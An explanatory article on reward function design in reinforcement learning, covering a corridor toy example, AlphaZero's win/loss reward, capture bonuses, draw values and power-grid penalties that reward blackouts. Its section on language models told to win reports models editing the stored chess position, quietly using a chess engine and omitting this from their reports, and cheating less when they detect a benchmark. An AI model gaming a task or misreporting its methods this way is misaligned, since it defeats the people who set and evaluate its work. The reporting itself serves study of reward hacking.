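# Reward function design in reinforcement learning, and how a naive reward produces unwanted behaviour

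## How a reward function shapes what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. A person writes a rule, called the reward function, that produces a number after every action, and the program searches for behaviour that maximises the total. In supervised learning, by contrast, the program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build backgammon and Go players, to control robots and energy storage, and more recently to train language models.

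The reward function is the rule that produces the agent's numerical rewards. It is often only a few lines of code, but the designer has to use it to tell the program most of what it needs to know about the task.

### A corridor with three squares

A small example illustrates the basic terms. A robot starts in square A of a corridor with three squares in a row, A, B and C, and its designer wants it to reach C. The program that steers the robot is the *agent*. Everything the agent acts on, including the robot's wheels, is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the *state*, which should include everything about the past that affects what happens next. Here the state is just the robot's square. The agent then picks an *action*, left or right. Going left from A runs the robot into a wall and leaves it in A. The reward function assigns each step a number, the *reward*, which is 10 if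 the step enters C and 0 otherwise. One run from the start in A to the arrival in C is an *episode*.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole episode. That number is the *return*, the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

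R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 delay makes no difference. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

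Under "always go right" the rewards are 0 and then 10, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The coin-tossing policy takes a little more work, because its return varies from one episode to the next. What matters is the *expected* return, the average over very many episodes. Call it *a* when the robot stands in A and *b* when it stands in B. From A, half the tosses leave the robot in A and half take it to B, at the cost of one step's delay either way. From B, half the tosses earn 10 at once and half send the robot back to A. So:

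a = 0.5 × 0.9a + 0.5 × 0.9b

b = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9a

Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 6.47 and b ≈ 7.91. Tossing a coin is about two and a half points worse than going right.

An *optimal policy* is a policy π with the highest expected return, E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], under a given reward function. Here E is the average over episodes in which the agent follows π. A reward function can have more than one optimal policy. In this corridor, with these rewards, the optimal policy is "always go right".

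The numbers *a* and *b* also form a *value function*, which gives the expected return from each state onward. For the policy of always going right, the values are 9 in A and 10 in B. A real agent seldom has the exact values, so it works with estimates.

None of this arithmetic mentions the designer's wish that the robot should reach C. Here are the same corridor and the same two policies under different reward rules, together with a policy that paces between A and B for ever:

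| Reward rule | γ | Always right | Coin toss | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on entering C | 0.9 | 9 | 6.47 | 0 |
| 10 on entering C | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| −1 for every move | 1 | −2 | −6 | falls without limit |
| 10 on entering C, plus 2 for every move | 0.9 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 20 |
| −10 on entering C | 0.9 | −9 | −6.47 | 0 |

Without discounting, the coin toss earns the same total reward as going straight to C, although it takes six moves on average instead of two. The total doesn't depend on speed. Subtracting a point for every move restores the preference for speed. A designer might instead add two points for every move to encourage the agent to keep going. With discounting, pacing forever is then worth 20, more than any policy that reaches C, so the optimal agent never gets there.

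### How rewards change behaviour

The policies so far were given. A learning agent has to find a good one, and it can use rewards to do this in two main ways.

In one family of methods, the agent keeps a table of estimates, with an entry for the return it can expect after taking each action in each square. All entries start at 0. After each action, the agent sees the reward and the new square, and moves the entry for that action part of the way (say half) towards a target. The target is the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the highest entry for the new square.

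Suppose the robot happens to go right twice in its first episode. The step out of A earns nothing and leads to a square whose entries are still 0, so its entry stays at 0. The step into C earns 10, so the entry for "right in B" rises to 5. If the robot goes right twice again, the step out of A now leads to a square worth 5, so its target is 4.5 and its entry rises to 2.25, while "right in B" rises to 7.5. A third such episode raises the two entries to 4.5 and 8.75, and with more episodes they approach 9 and 10. The reward at C has raised the entry for going right in A, even though that step never earns anything itself. Since the agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry, going right becomes its usual move.

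The agent usually takes the action that looks best, but it sometimes tries others because it also has to explore. An agent that had always gone left in A would have a table full of zeros and no reason to change.

The other family, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly. The agent stores a probability for each action, plays an episode, and raises the probabilities of the actions it took, by more when the return was higher. An episode that goes straight to C has a return of 9, and one that bumps into the wall once on the way has a return of 8.1. If left and right start out equally likely, right becomes more likely than left over many episodes. Many practical systems combine the two approaches, using a value function to evaluate outcomes and a separate set of probabilities to choose actions.

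Neither procedure gives the agent the programmer's reason for choosing those rewards. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, invites readers to go through the algorithms in their textbook step by step and see that no step has anything to do with what the programmer had in mind. If C is also the only lit square in the corridor, the rewards fit "go to C", "go to the light" and "go right" equally well, so training in that corridor cannot distinguish between them.

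Language models also receive a description of the task in words. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) therefore distinguishes two failures that are often both called reward hacking. In one, training reinforces undesired behaviour because it scores highly under the reward function. In the other, a model cheats on a task that its instructions describe. The model reads its instructions, but the reward function is separate from them and can conflict with them.

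Reversing the signs in a reward function can reverse what an agent learns. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If only the two signs were swapped, training would produce an expert at losing. If the original program became superhuman at Reversi, the altered one would become superhuman at "Anti-Reversi", a different game with its own skills, since the opponent is also trying to lose. This is a thought experiment, but the result follows directly from how the algorithm works. The bottom row of the corridor table shows the same effect, where a reward of −10 for entering C exactly reverses the ranking of the three policies.

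In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a reward only makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. On this account, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin builds up routines for spotting rubbish, grasping it and dropping it in, but this does not imply that the robot wants the reward itself. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms, including the table method above, end up with an optimal policy. Turner replies that these theorems assume an agent that tries everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

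He has since restricted the argument to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection even to this narrower claim from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The disagreement matters a good deal for predicting what a very capable agent would do in a situation it never met in training, but less for writing a reward function, because on either view that function determines which behaviour training strengthens.

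### Reward, value, performance and purpose

In a hospital version of the corridor example, the robot carries medicine to a ward at C. This version involves four things that people regularly confuse.

The *reward function* is the code that scores each step, and it gives 10 for entering C. The *value function* is the agent's forecast of the return still to come, which is 9 in A and 10 in B. The *performance measure* is what the hospital uses to judge the robot, perhaps the share of deliveries over a month that arrive within five minutes. The *goal* is the reason for having a robot, which is to get patients the right medicine in time.

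Confusing reward with value leads people to misjudge single steps. The move from A to B looks worthless because it earns a reward of 0, yet it is half of the best policy. Bista (2026) lists this confusion first among the practical pitfalls in the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The designer writes the reward function and can change it quickly, but can influence the value function only indirectly because it comes out of training.

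Reward and performance measure are easier to confuse, since both are scores. But the reward has to be computed thousands or millions of times during training, from things a program can read immediately. A performance measure can be taken a month later and can include the nurses' opinions. Keeping the two separate helps a designer detect a faulty reward. A rising return shows only that the agent is doing better by the reward function. If the return rises while the delivery figures stay flat, something is wrong with the reward, and a designer who looked only at the return would miss it. Much reward design is a loop in which the designer trains the agent, judges it by criteria that are not in the code, adjusts the reward and tries again.

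The performance measure can itself fall short of the goal. A robot that brings the wrong medicine in four minutes counts as a success.

Byrnes writes in the discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that conflating a reward function with "goals" is a common mistake, and that the two are "related but different". One of his examples is a penalty for lying, which can only be applied when something detects the lie and so is actually a penalty for getting caught. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, identify another source of difference: reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A bonus for each metre a hospital robot travels towards the ward would be such a reward, because the hospital values that distance only as a means of getting the robot there.

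### The attention that reward functions get

Much depends on the reward function, but Byrnes complains that the field spends little time on it. He writes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the other "299½ pages" devoted in one way or another to maximising it.

The survey chapter *Reward Function Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that mainstream research has been preoccupied with learning algorithms and has treated the reward signal as given. Similarly, the slides for *Designing Reward Functions*, a class in an introductory Harvard course, note that the reward function was "pre-defined" when students studied decision processes. Researchers probably focus on algorithms partly because a better way to maximise rewards is useful for every task and is easier to prove theorems about, while a better reward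 for a hospital robot is useful only for hospital robots.

Recent teaching pays somewhat more attention to reward design. That Harvard class aims to make students think about the choice of reward, using a ride-sharing service as its example. The section on reward design in the opening chapter of Bista's book still fits on one page out of more than 480, but later chapters return to the subject, with sections on separating reward from metrics, rewards for communication networks and reasoning models, and agents that exploit their reward functions. Byrnes is right about the proportions, though "a few paragraphs" understates the coverage in a book like this one.

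## Rewarding a win at chess: when a reward is easy to write

The usual reward function for a chess-playing agent gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. Without discounting, the return of an episode equals the result of the game.

AlphaZero learned chess from this reward. It started from random play, with almost no built-in knowledge of the game except its rules, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

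### How AlphaZero learned from the result

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and +1. The number v forecasts the result of the game and serves as the agent's value function.

From the current position, the search simulates continuations, favouring moves with a high p, moves that lead to positions with a high v, and moves it has rarely tried. During training it runs 800 simulations for each move, which takes about 40 milliseconds. It tries some moves far more often than others, and the counts give a second set of move probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own because they come from looking ahead. AlphaZero picks its move according to π, then does the same for the other side. When the game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules as z = +1,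 0 or −1.

Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity smaller for positions from these games:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large network weights

The first term pulls the forecast towards the result. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and it shrinks as the forecast falls. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The next games use the improved network, so the search finds better moves, and the cycle repeats. The result, z, is the only part of the procedure that distinguishes good chess from bad.

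AlphaZero trained for nine hours, over 44 million games. After four hours it was already ahead of Stockfish, a leading chess program that evaluates positions using features that human experts designed. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

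### One number for a whole game

A reward that is zero at almost every step is called a *sparse reward*. A player who makes 40 moves in a game receives 39 zeros and one result. If the result is −1, the mistake may have come on move 15, and the 25 moves after it may have been excellent. The *credit assignment* problem is working out which moves deserve credit or blame.

AlphaZero works out which moves were good by averaging results over many games. Training labels every position in a game with the final result, including positions in which the eventual loser stood better. A single label is therefore unreliable, but the errors cancel over many games. Suppose the agent reaches a certain kind of position 100 times and goes on to win 60 games, draw 25 and lose 15, for an average result of 0.45. After one particular pawn move, it wins 30 games, draws 20 and loses 50, for an average of −0.2. The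 drop of 0.65 shows that the pawn move was a mistake, although its own reward was 0. Exact positions seldom recur in chess, so the network has to apply what it learns from one position to similar ones.

An older method learns before the game ends. Sutton (1988) traces it to a draughts program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. Samuel's program used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation. The robot in the corridor learned in the same way when the entry for "right in B" raised the entry for "right in A".

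Both methods need results that vary. A beginner training against Stockfish would lose every game, so every move would get the label −1 and the labels would not distinguish good moves from bad ones. If the agent wins with probability q and otherwise loses, the variance of the result is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when q is 0.5 and only about 0.04 when q is 0.01.

Self-play keeps q near one half. Even random players sometimes reach checkmate, and each such game gives one side +1 and the other −1, so the network gets an example of each. As the agent improves, so does its opponent, and the games stay close. The signal weakens at high levels of play because strong players draw many of their games.

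A larger game makes a good policy harder to find, but a win is no harder to define. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It also reports that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for a Go program to follow. AlphaZero learned all three games with one design, and the reward function needed no extra work for the larger ones.

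### Rewarding captures

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise rewarding a chess-playing agent only for winning, and never for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Rewarding such subgoals could mean the agent needs fewer than forty-four million practice games, but it might find a way to achieve them without winning, for instance by taking pieces even when that loses the game.

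In their 2025 Edinburgh lecture on reward, David Abel and Michael Herrmann add bonuses to the usual reward: 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen. They warn that such bonuses can change the optimal behaviour. Taking eight pawns, two bishops and the queen earns 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.7, which is more than the reward for a win.

| Game | Win/loss reward | With capture bonuses |
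|---|---|---|
| Quick win, no captures | 1 | 1 |
| Draw after taking eight pawns, two bishops and the queen | 0 | 1.7 |
| Loss after the same captures | −1 | 0.7 |
| Win after the same captures | 1 | 2.7 |

The bonuses can lead an agent to risk losing a game it could win at once, even though the best outcome in the table is still a win. Suppose the agent can give checkmate immediately, or take the queen first and then win with probability q and lose otherwise. Checkmate earns 1. Taking the queen earns an average of 0.5 + q − (1 − q) = 2q − 0.5, which is more than 1 whenever q is above 0.75. An optimal agent would therefore accept nearly a one-in-four chance of losing to take the queen. If it could collect all 1.7 points in bonuses before the game was decided, it would accept a chance of losing of almost 85%.

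Capture bonuses also disturb self-play. Under the win/loss reward, the two sides' returns always add up to 0. With the bonuses, two copies of the agent can capture each other's pieces, draw, and earn 1.7 each. A designer could make the returns add up to 0 again by subtracting the same amount from the side that loses the piece, but the agent would still pass up a checkmate to take a queen. It would also be penalised immediately for every sacrifice. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish.

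Knowing what a queen is worth is still useful. Sutton and Barto suggest putting such knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value function, where experience can correct it. An agent can also discover it unaided. Silver and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which Beal and Smith's program learned the values of the pieces purely by self-play, starting from random numbers. The section "Rewards for intermediate steps" explains a safe way to add intermediate rewards.

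### Five conditions for an easy reward

The win/loss reward works for AlphaZero at chess because the rules define the outcome, the program can observe it, nothing outside the board matters, the agent can make only legal moves, and an opponent exploits weak play.

The rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win, including whether a position is checkmate. Now suppose that a chess club wants a program that gives beginners an enjoyable and instructive game, which no rule defines. If the designer keeps the reward of +1 for a win, the program will beat each beginner as reliably as it can. If the designer rewards long games instead, the program may shuffle its pieces back and forth. Any reward function for this task is a guess about what the club would like, and the designer can check whether the guess is right only by asking the beginners.

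A definition of winning is of little use in training unless the program can apply it. AlphaZero holds the whole board in memory and can check for mate instantly, even in games it only simulates. If the same agent controlled a robot arm and played on a wooden board viewed through a camera, its reward would depend on how image software interpreted the picture. If moving the arm in front of the lens caused the software to classify a lost position as a win, training would reinforce that movement just as it would reinforce a good rook move.

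Even for the purely digital version, Silver and colleagues needed to add a rule that isn't part of chess. They stopped games that ran past a maximum length and scored them as draws. A player in a hopeless position who stalls until the cutoff therefore earns 0 instead of −1. The incentive to stall is small if the cutoff is well beyond the length of a normal game, but it comes from the training program and has nothing to do with playing well.

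The reward also depends only on the game's result, which is harmless as long as the agent can't affect anything else that people care about. AlphaZero's training fixed the number of simulations per move. If the agent could instead rent extra computers during a game, the bill wouldn't reduce its reward, so spending any amount would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning from 90% to 90.1%. To prevent this, the designer would have to decide how many dollars a win is worth, which the rules of chess don't specify.

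This condition separates chess from the control of a national power grid. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004) names master-level chess and grid control as tasks that people can hardly perform but can score. A grid can be scored, but the score has to cover both efficiency and protection against failure, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

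AlphaZero also cannot cheat. Its network produces probabilities for 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before the agent chooses, so the reward function doesn't need to penalize cheating. Without that filter, the designer would have to add a penalty, and its size would depend on how often the program detected illegal moves. An illegal move that turns a certain loss into a certain win gains 2 points. If the program detected only one such move in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points to outweigh the gain on average.

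How much chess an agent must learn to earn a reward for winning depends on its opponent. If a fixed opponent always falls for the same four-move checkmate, the agent can earn +1 in every game by learning those four moves. This policy is optimal, even though the agent has learned almost no chess. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so the checkmate stops working once the network learns the defence. The reward function is identical in the two cases, so whether it is a good one depends partly on the opponent.

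Go and shogi meet the same five conditions, which helps explain why the reward carried over to them so easily. Few tasks outside games meet all five.

### Never losing, and the value of a draw

Small changes to the chess reward can ruin it. If a designer wants a program that never loses, they might set a reward of −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. The expected return is minus the probability of losing, so it can never be above 0. An agent that never starts a game earns 0, which makes never playing an optimal policy. AlphaZero lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, an average reward of −0.006 a game, so it would score worse than a program that refuses every game. A program that always won or drew would also earn 0, but playing that well is far harder to learn than refusing to play.

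Restoring the +1 for a win only partly fixes the problem. AlphaZero averaged (155 − 6)/1,000 = 0.149 per game in that match, so it does better by playing than by refusing. A beginner facing Stockfish can expect about −1 per game and would do better to refuse. The usual reward still works because AlphaZero has no action for declining a game. If an agent does have one, the designer can score a refusal as a loss, as tournaments do when a player fails to turn up. The same problem arises in many other tasks where the agent can do nothing, and the section "Rewards that can be earned without doing the task" covers the general case.

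Language models have produced a version of the never-lose result from instructions alone. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a game of noughts and crosses to three models and asked each for its next action. The model played X, and O already held squares 1, 3 and 5, which threatened both diagonals. X could block only one, so every legal move lost against a perfect opponent. The description also included the option of ending the session.

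When the instructions told the models never to consider a move that would lead to losing, they chose to quit in 51% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. When Malmqvist left out the system prompt, which contained these instructions, they always made a legal move. Malmqvist counts quitting as a way of gaming the task, but it was also the most literal way to obey, since every legal move would lead to losing. No game was running, so the experiment tested only what the models said they would do.

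The value of a draw is a subtler choice. The rules rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they don't fix the distances between them. Call the reward for a draw d, and keep +1 and −1 for the other results. A cautious line of play that always draws earns d. A sharp line that wins with probability w and loses with probability l earns, on average,

w − l + d(1 − w − l)

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw d, and the agent must choose between a certain draw and a risky line that wins with probability w and loses with probability l. The risky line has the higher expected reward when (w − l)/(w + l) is greater than d. If it wins 40% of the time, loses 45% and draws the rest, the left-hand side is about −0.06. The agent should then take the draw at d = 0, AlphaZero's setting. It should take the risky line at d = −1/3, which is equivalent to football's three points for a win,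 one for a draw and none for a loss. At d = 0.5, it should prefer the draw even to a line that wins 60% of the time and loses only 25%.

The right reward for a draw depends on why the designer wants the program to play. A tournament leader who needs only a draw in the last round should play differently from a rival who has to win, although both play by the same rules. The choice matters a lot at a high level, since 839 of AlphaZero's 1,000 games against Stockfish were draws.

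The reward for a draw, d, also affects training. With d = 0.5, two equal players average 0 over their decisive games but earn 0.5 each from every draw. Both copies of a self-playing agent would gain by repeating moves until the game was drawn, and an agent that did so would get little practice at winning. Setting d to 0 keeps the two sides' interests exactly opposed.

### Language models told to win

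In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies the behaviour of AI systems, tested language models without the restriction to legal moves. The models were instructed to win rather than trained on a chess reward, and their environment let them do more than move pieces.

In *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), each model played Black against Stockfish and entered its moves through a general-purpose computer interface, so it could also reach other parts of the system. Some models used a chess engine to choose their moves, and some altered the game's files.

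The researchers also gave the models a place to write down their reasoning. In one losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that the task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", according to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025). The model then changed the stored position in its favour.

According to the first reports, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* reports that older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers nudged them with extra prompts. Palisade later revised its figures. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, gives the new figures as 36% of 123 runs for o1-preview and 88% for OpenAI's later model o3, which never won a game by normal play.

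Such rates depend heavily on the wording of the task. In Malmqvist's noughts-and-crosses test, none of the three models proposed altering the game when they had no system prompt. They did so in at most 6% of their answers when the prompt only told them to aim to win, and in 63% to 81% when it described a player who always finds a creative way to win.

Newer models still do this in some settings. Goodhart Labs, a group that tests models for cheating, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its chess ability and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine available in its environment in 18 of 20 games, as echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated the test closely and found that Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Astra never mentioned the engine in its final report.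 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports that Astra also downloaded and ran a human-written bot during a tournament of the strategy game StarCraft.

Hoang doubts that this should count as cheating. The prompt used the phrase "your ability", and a model trained to use tools could reasonably count the tools around it as part of its ability. When Hoang defined the phrase as only the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Five games can't establish a rate of zero, since a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still avoid it in all five about once in twenty tries. But the difference from 20 out of 20 is too large to attribute to chance.

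An obvious reply to Hoang is that chess has well-known rules, and a player who consults an engine in a test of chess skill is breaking them whether or not anyone says so. The echohive trial gives this reply some support. It placed a 95-word appeal to honesty and integrity before the task, without mentioning engines. Astra used the engine in 3 of 10 games without the appeal and in none of the 10 games with it, all of which it lost. If the model did respond to the appeal, it must have been able to work out what the test was for. The evidence is weak, though, because if the appeal had made no difference, all three cases of engine use would still have fallen in the group without it about one time in ten.

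The baseline of 3 in 10 is also far below the rate Goodhart Labs found for the same model. The two tests ran the model with different software, and echohive set its reasoning effort to medium, so either difference could explain the gap. Rates also vary between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on Goodhart Labs' wider benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and its Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one of the lab's test environments, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began by announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour, so a low score in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

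## Punishing shipped electricity: how a penalty teaches an agent to ship nothing

Power lines heat up when they carry electricity, which wastes energy. Suppose a designer wants an agent to reduce this waste. The agent decides how much electricity to send from a power station to a town, and the designer deducts 1 point for every megawatt-hour (MWh) it ships. For scale, the average American home used about 11 MWh in 2018, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020). This is a thought experiment, but people who train agents on simulated power grids have to guard against similar problems.

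In each step the agent can ship 0, 50 or 100 MWh. The town uses 95 MWh per step, and it needs a shipment of 100 because 5 MWh turn into heat on the way. The reward is −1 for each MWh shipped, so the optimal policy is to ship nothing and leave the town dark. The designer wanted the grid to supply the town while wasting less energy, but the reward includes nothing for supplying the town.

An agent finds this policy quickly. If it uses the table method from the corridor example and each episode lasts one step, the target for an entry is the reward. All three entries start at 0. Suppose the agent first ships 100 MWh. It receives −100, and the entry moves halfway to that value, to −50. The other two entries are now higher, so the agent tries 50 MWh, and that entry falls to −25. The highest entry is now the 0 for shipping nothing, so the agent ships nothing, receives 0, and the entry stays at 0.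 From the fourth episode on, the agent ships electricity only when it explores, and each such shipment lowers an entry further. A second try at 100 MWh lowers its entry to −75, and a third to −87.5.

A policy-gradient agent stops shipping more gradually. If it starts with a probability of one third for each action, its average score is −50. Shipping nothing scores 50 points above that average, and shipping 100 MWh scores 50 below it. In one standard version of the method, with a learning rate of 0.01, the probabilities of shipping 0, 50 and 100 MWh change to about 39%, 33% and 28% after one update and to 45%, 32% and 23% after two. The average shipment drops from 50 MWh to 44 and then to 39, and further updates push it towards zero.

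### Charging only for the losses

The designer could penalise only the electricity wasted as heat, but the agent would still do best by shipping nothing. Kelly and colleagues explain that the heating in a wire grows with the square of the current. At a fixed voltage, doubling the shipment doubles the current and so quadruples the loss. Suppose the loss on the line in this example is 0.0005 times the square of the MWh shipped. Shipments of 100, 50 and 0 MWh then lose 5, 1.25 and 0 MWh. With a penalty of 1 point per MWh lost, the three actions score −5, −1.25 and 0.

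The new charge is better in one way, though. Suppose there is a second, identical line to the town. Sending 50 MWh down each line loses 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 MWh instead of 5, which is the kind of saving the designer hoped for. The charge on losses rewards this saving, giving −2.5 instead of −5, while the charge on shipping gives −100 either way. If the agent had to ship 100 MWh and could choose only the route, charging for losses would work well, at least within a single step. It fails here because the agent also chooses how much to ship.

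Dividing the loss by the amount shipped doesn't help either, because the loss per MWh also falls as the shipment shrinks. It is 0.05 for a shipment of 100 MWh and 0.025 for a shipment of 50 MWh. At a shipment of zero the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, so the programmer has to pick a value.

### Paying for delivery

A more promising fix is to reward the agent for the electricity the town receives. The new reward function keeps the penalty of 1 point per MWh shipped and adds v points per MWh delivered. If the line lost nothing, each MWh shipped would yield a net reward of v − 1 points, so the agent would ship only if v were greater than 1.

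Losses raise the threshold slightly. A shipment of 100 MWh delivers 95, so it scores above zero only when v is above 100/95, or about 1.05. At v = 1.04, shipping 100 MWh scores −1.2, while shipping 50 delivers 48.75 and scores 0.7, so the optimal policy is to supply about half the town. Full supply becomes the best of the three actions only when v is above about 1.08.

A generous payment creates the opposite problem. Set v = 2 and let the agent also ship 200 MWh, of which 20 turn into heat and 180 arrive:

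| Shipped | Delivered | Charge of 1 per MWh shipped | Same, plus 2 per MWh delivered | Same, but paying for at most 95 MWh | Charge on shipping, plus a charge of 2 per MWh of unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −190 |
| 50 | 48.75 | −50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | −142.5 |
| 100 | 95 | −100 | 90 | 90 | −100 |
| 200 | 180 | −200 | 160 | −10 | −200 |

Without a cap on the payment, the agent sends the town nearly twice what it can use. On a real grid, this would be wasteful and dangerous. Kelly and colleagues note that generating more power than is demanded raises the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, and that a deviation of more than about 2 hertz will probably bring down the whole grid. Capping the payment at the town's demand makes 100 MWh the best shipment.

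The designer could get the same ranking by subtracting 2 points for every MWh the town needs and doesn't receive. Every score in the last column is 190 lower than the one beside it, because 190 is the full reward for delivering 95 MWh. Over a single step, the choice between the two methods makes no difference. Both require the designer to decide how many points an undelivered MWh should lose the agent. The alternative, discussed in "Whether an intention can be written as one number", is to make meeting demand a condition the agent must satisfy.

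### Crashing the grid early

Real grids run continuously, and simulations of them often cover a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. Suppose the agent now has to ship 100 MWh in every step and controls only how the lines are connected. The designer again penalizes losses, which worked well in the two-line example. Suppose also that a bad connection causes a blackout, which ends the episode.

An agent that runs the grid for the whole week loses 5 points a step and scores −5 × 2,016 = −10,080. An agent that causes a blackout at the end of the first step scores −5, so the optimal policy is to crash the grid immediately. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since at γ = 0.99 the full week still scores about −500, compared with −5 for the crash.

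The cause is the standard practice, described in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), of counting the value after termination as zero. If every reward is negative, every non-terminal state has a negative value, so zero is the best value available. If every reward is positive, the agent tries to keep the episode going because zero is then the worst value.

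An environment in *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of tests for learning algorithms, isolates this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The environment has two versions, which differ only in whether the agent receives +1 or −1 for every step. The best policy is to stay as long as possible when the reward is +1 and to leave immediately when it is −1.

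The same thing happens in larger tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes agents trained in small simulated rooms with rewards that a program had learned from demonstrations. With positive rewards, the agents failed in every room and always ran until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well in rooms where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a room with several ways to end it, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than a mixture of positive and negative rewards.

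So whether negative rewards are a good idea depends on whether an episode ends in success or failure. The corridor robot needed −1 per move because its episode ended when it reached its destination. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) likewise uses negative rewards for a landing task, because those episodes generally end in success. On a power grid, an early end means a blackout, so a reward that is negative at every step encourages the agent to cause one.

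### What a constant changes

The simplest fix is to add a fixed bonus b for every step. A policy that keeps the grid running for n steps then scores (b − 5) × n. With a bonus of 6, the full week scores 2,016 and an immediate crash scores 1. With a bonus of 4, the week scores −2,016 and the crash scores −1, so crashing is still the better policy. With a bonus of exactly 5, every policy scores 0.

The bonus has to cover losses on bad days as well as average ones. If losses rise to 8 points a step for the last two days of the week, an agent with a bonus of 6 nets −2 on each of those 576 steps, so its best policy is to run the grid for five days and then black it out.

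*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that, without discounting, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return by c times the number of steps. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the constant makes no difference to which policy is optimal. If the length varies, longer episodes gain more, and the optimal policy often changes.

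Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless in a discounted task that never ends. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every state's value by c and doesn't change the agent's preferences between actions. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 6 per step raises the value of running the grid forever by 600, from −500 to 100. If the grid could never fail, every state would gain the same amount. But the value after a blackout stays at zero, so the bonus makes running the grid more attractive compared with a blackout. The 2023 paper on terminal values says in passing that an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For an agent that can end its own episodes, this is wrong unless the value after the end rises too.

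An enormous bonus makes learning harder. At 1,000 points a step, the agent has to learn a very large value for every action, and small errors in those values can hide the 2.5 points it could save by using both lines.

The constant also distinguishes two repairs that looked interchangeable in the table. Suppose the reward again penalizes shipping. If the designer also rewards deliveries up to the town's demand, a full week of supply scores 90 × 2,016 = 181,440 points and a crash after one step scores 90. If the designer instead penalizes unmet demand, the full week scores −201,600 and the crash scores −100. The second rule teaches the agent to crash the grid, even though both rules rank the shipments within a step the same way.

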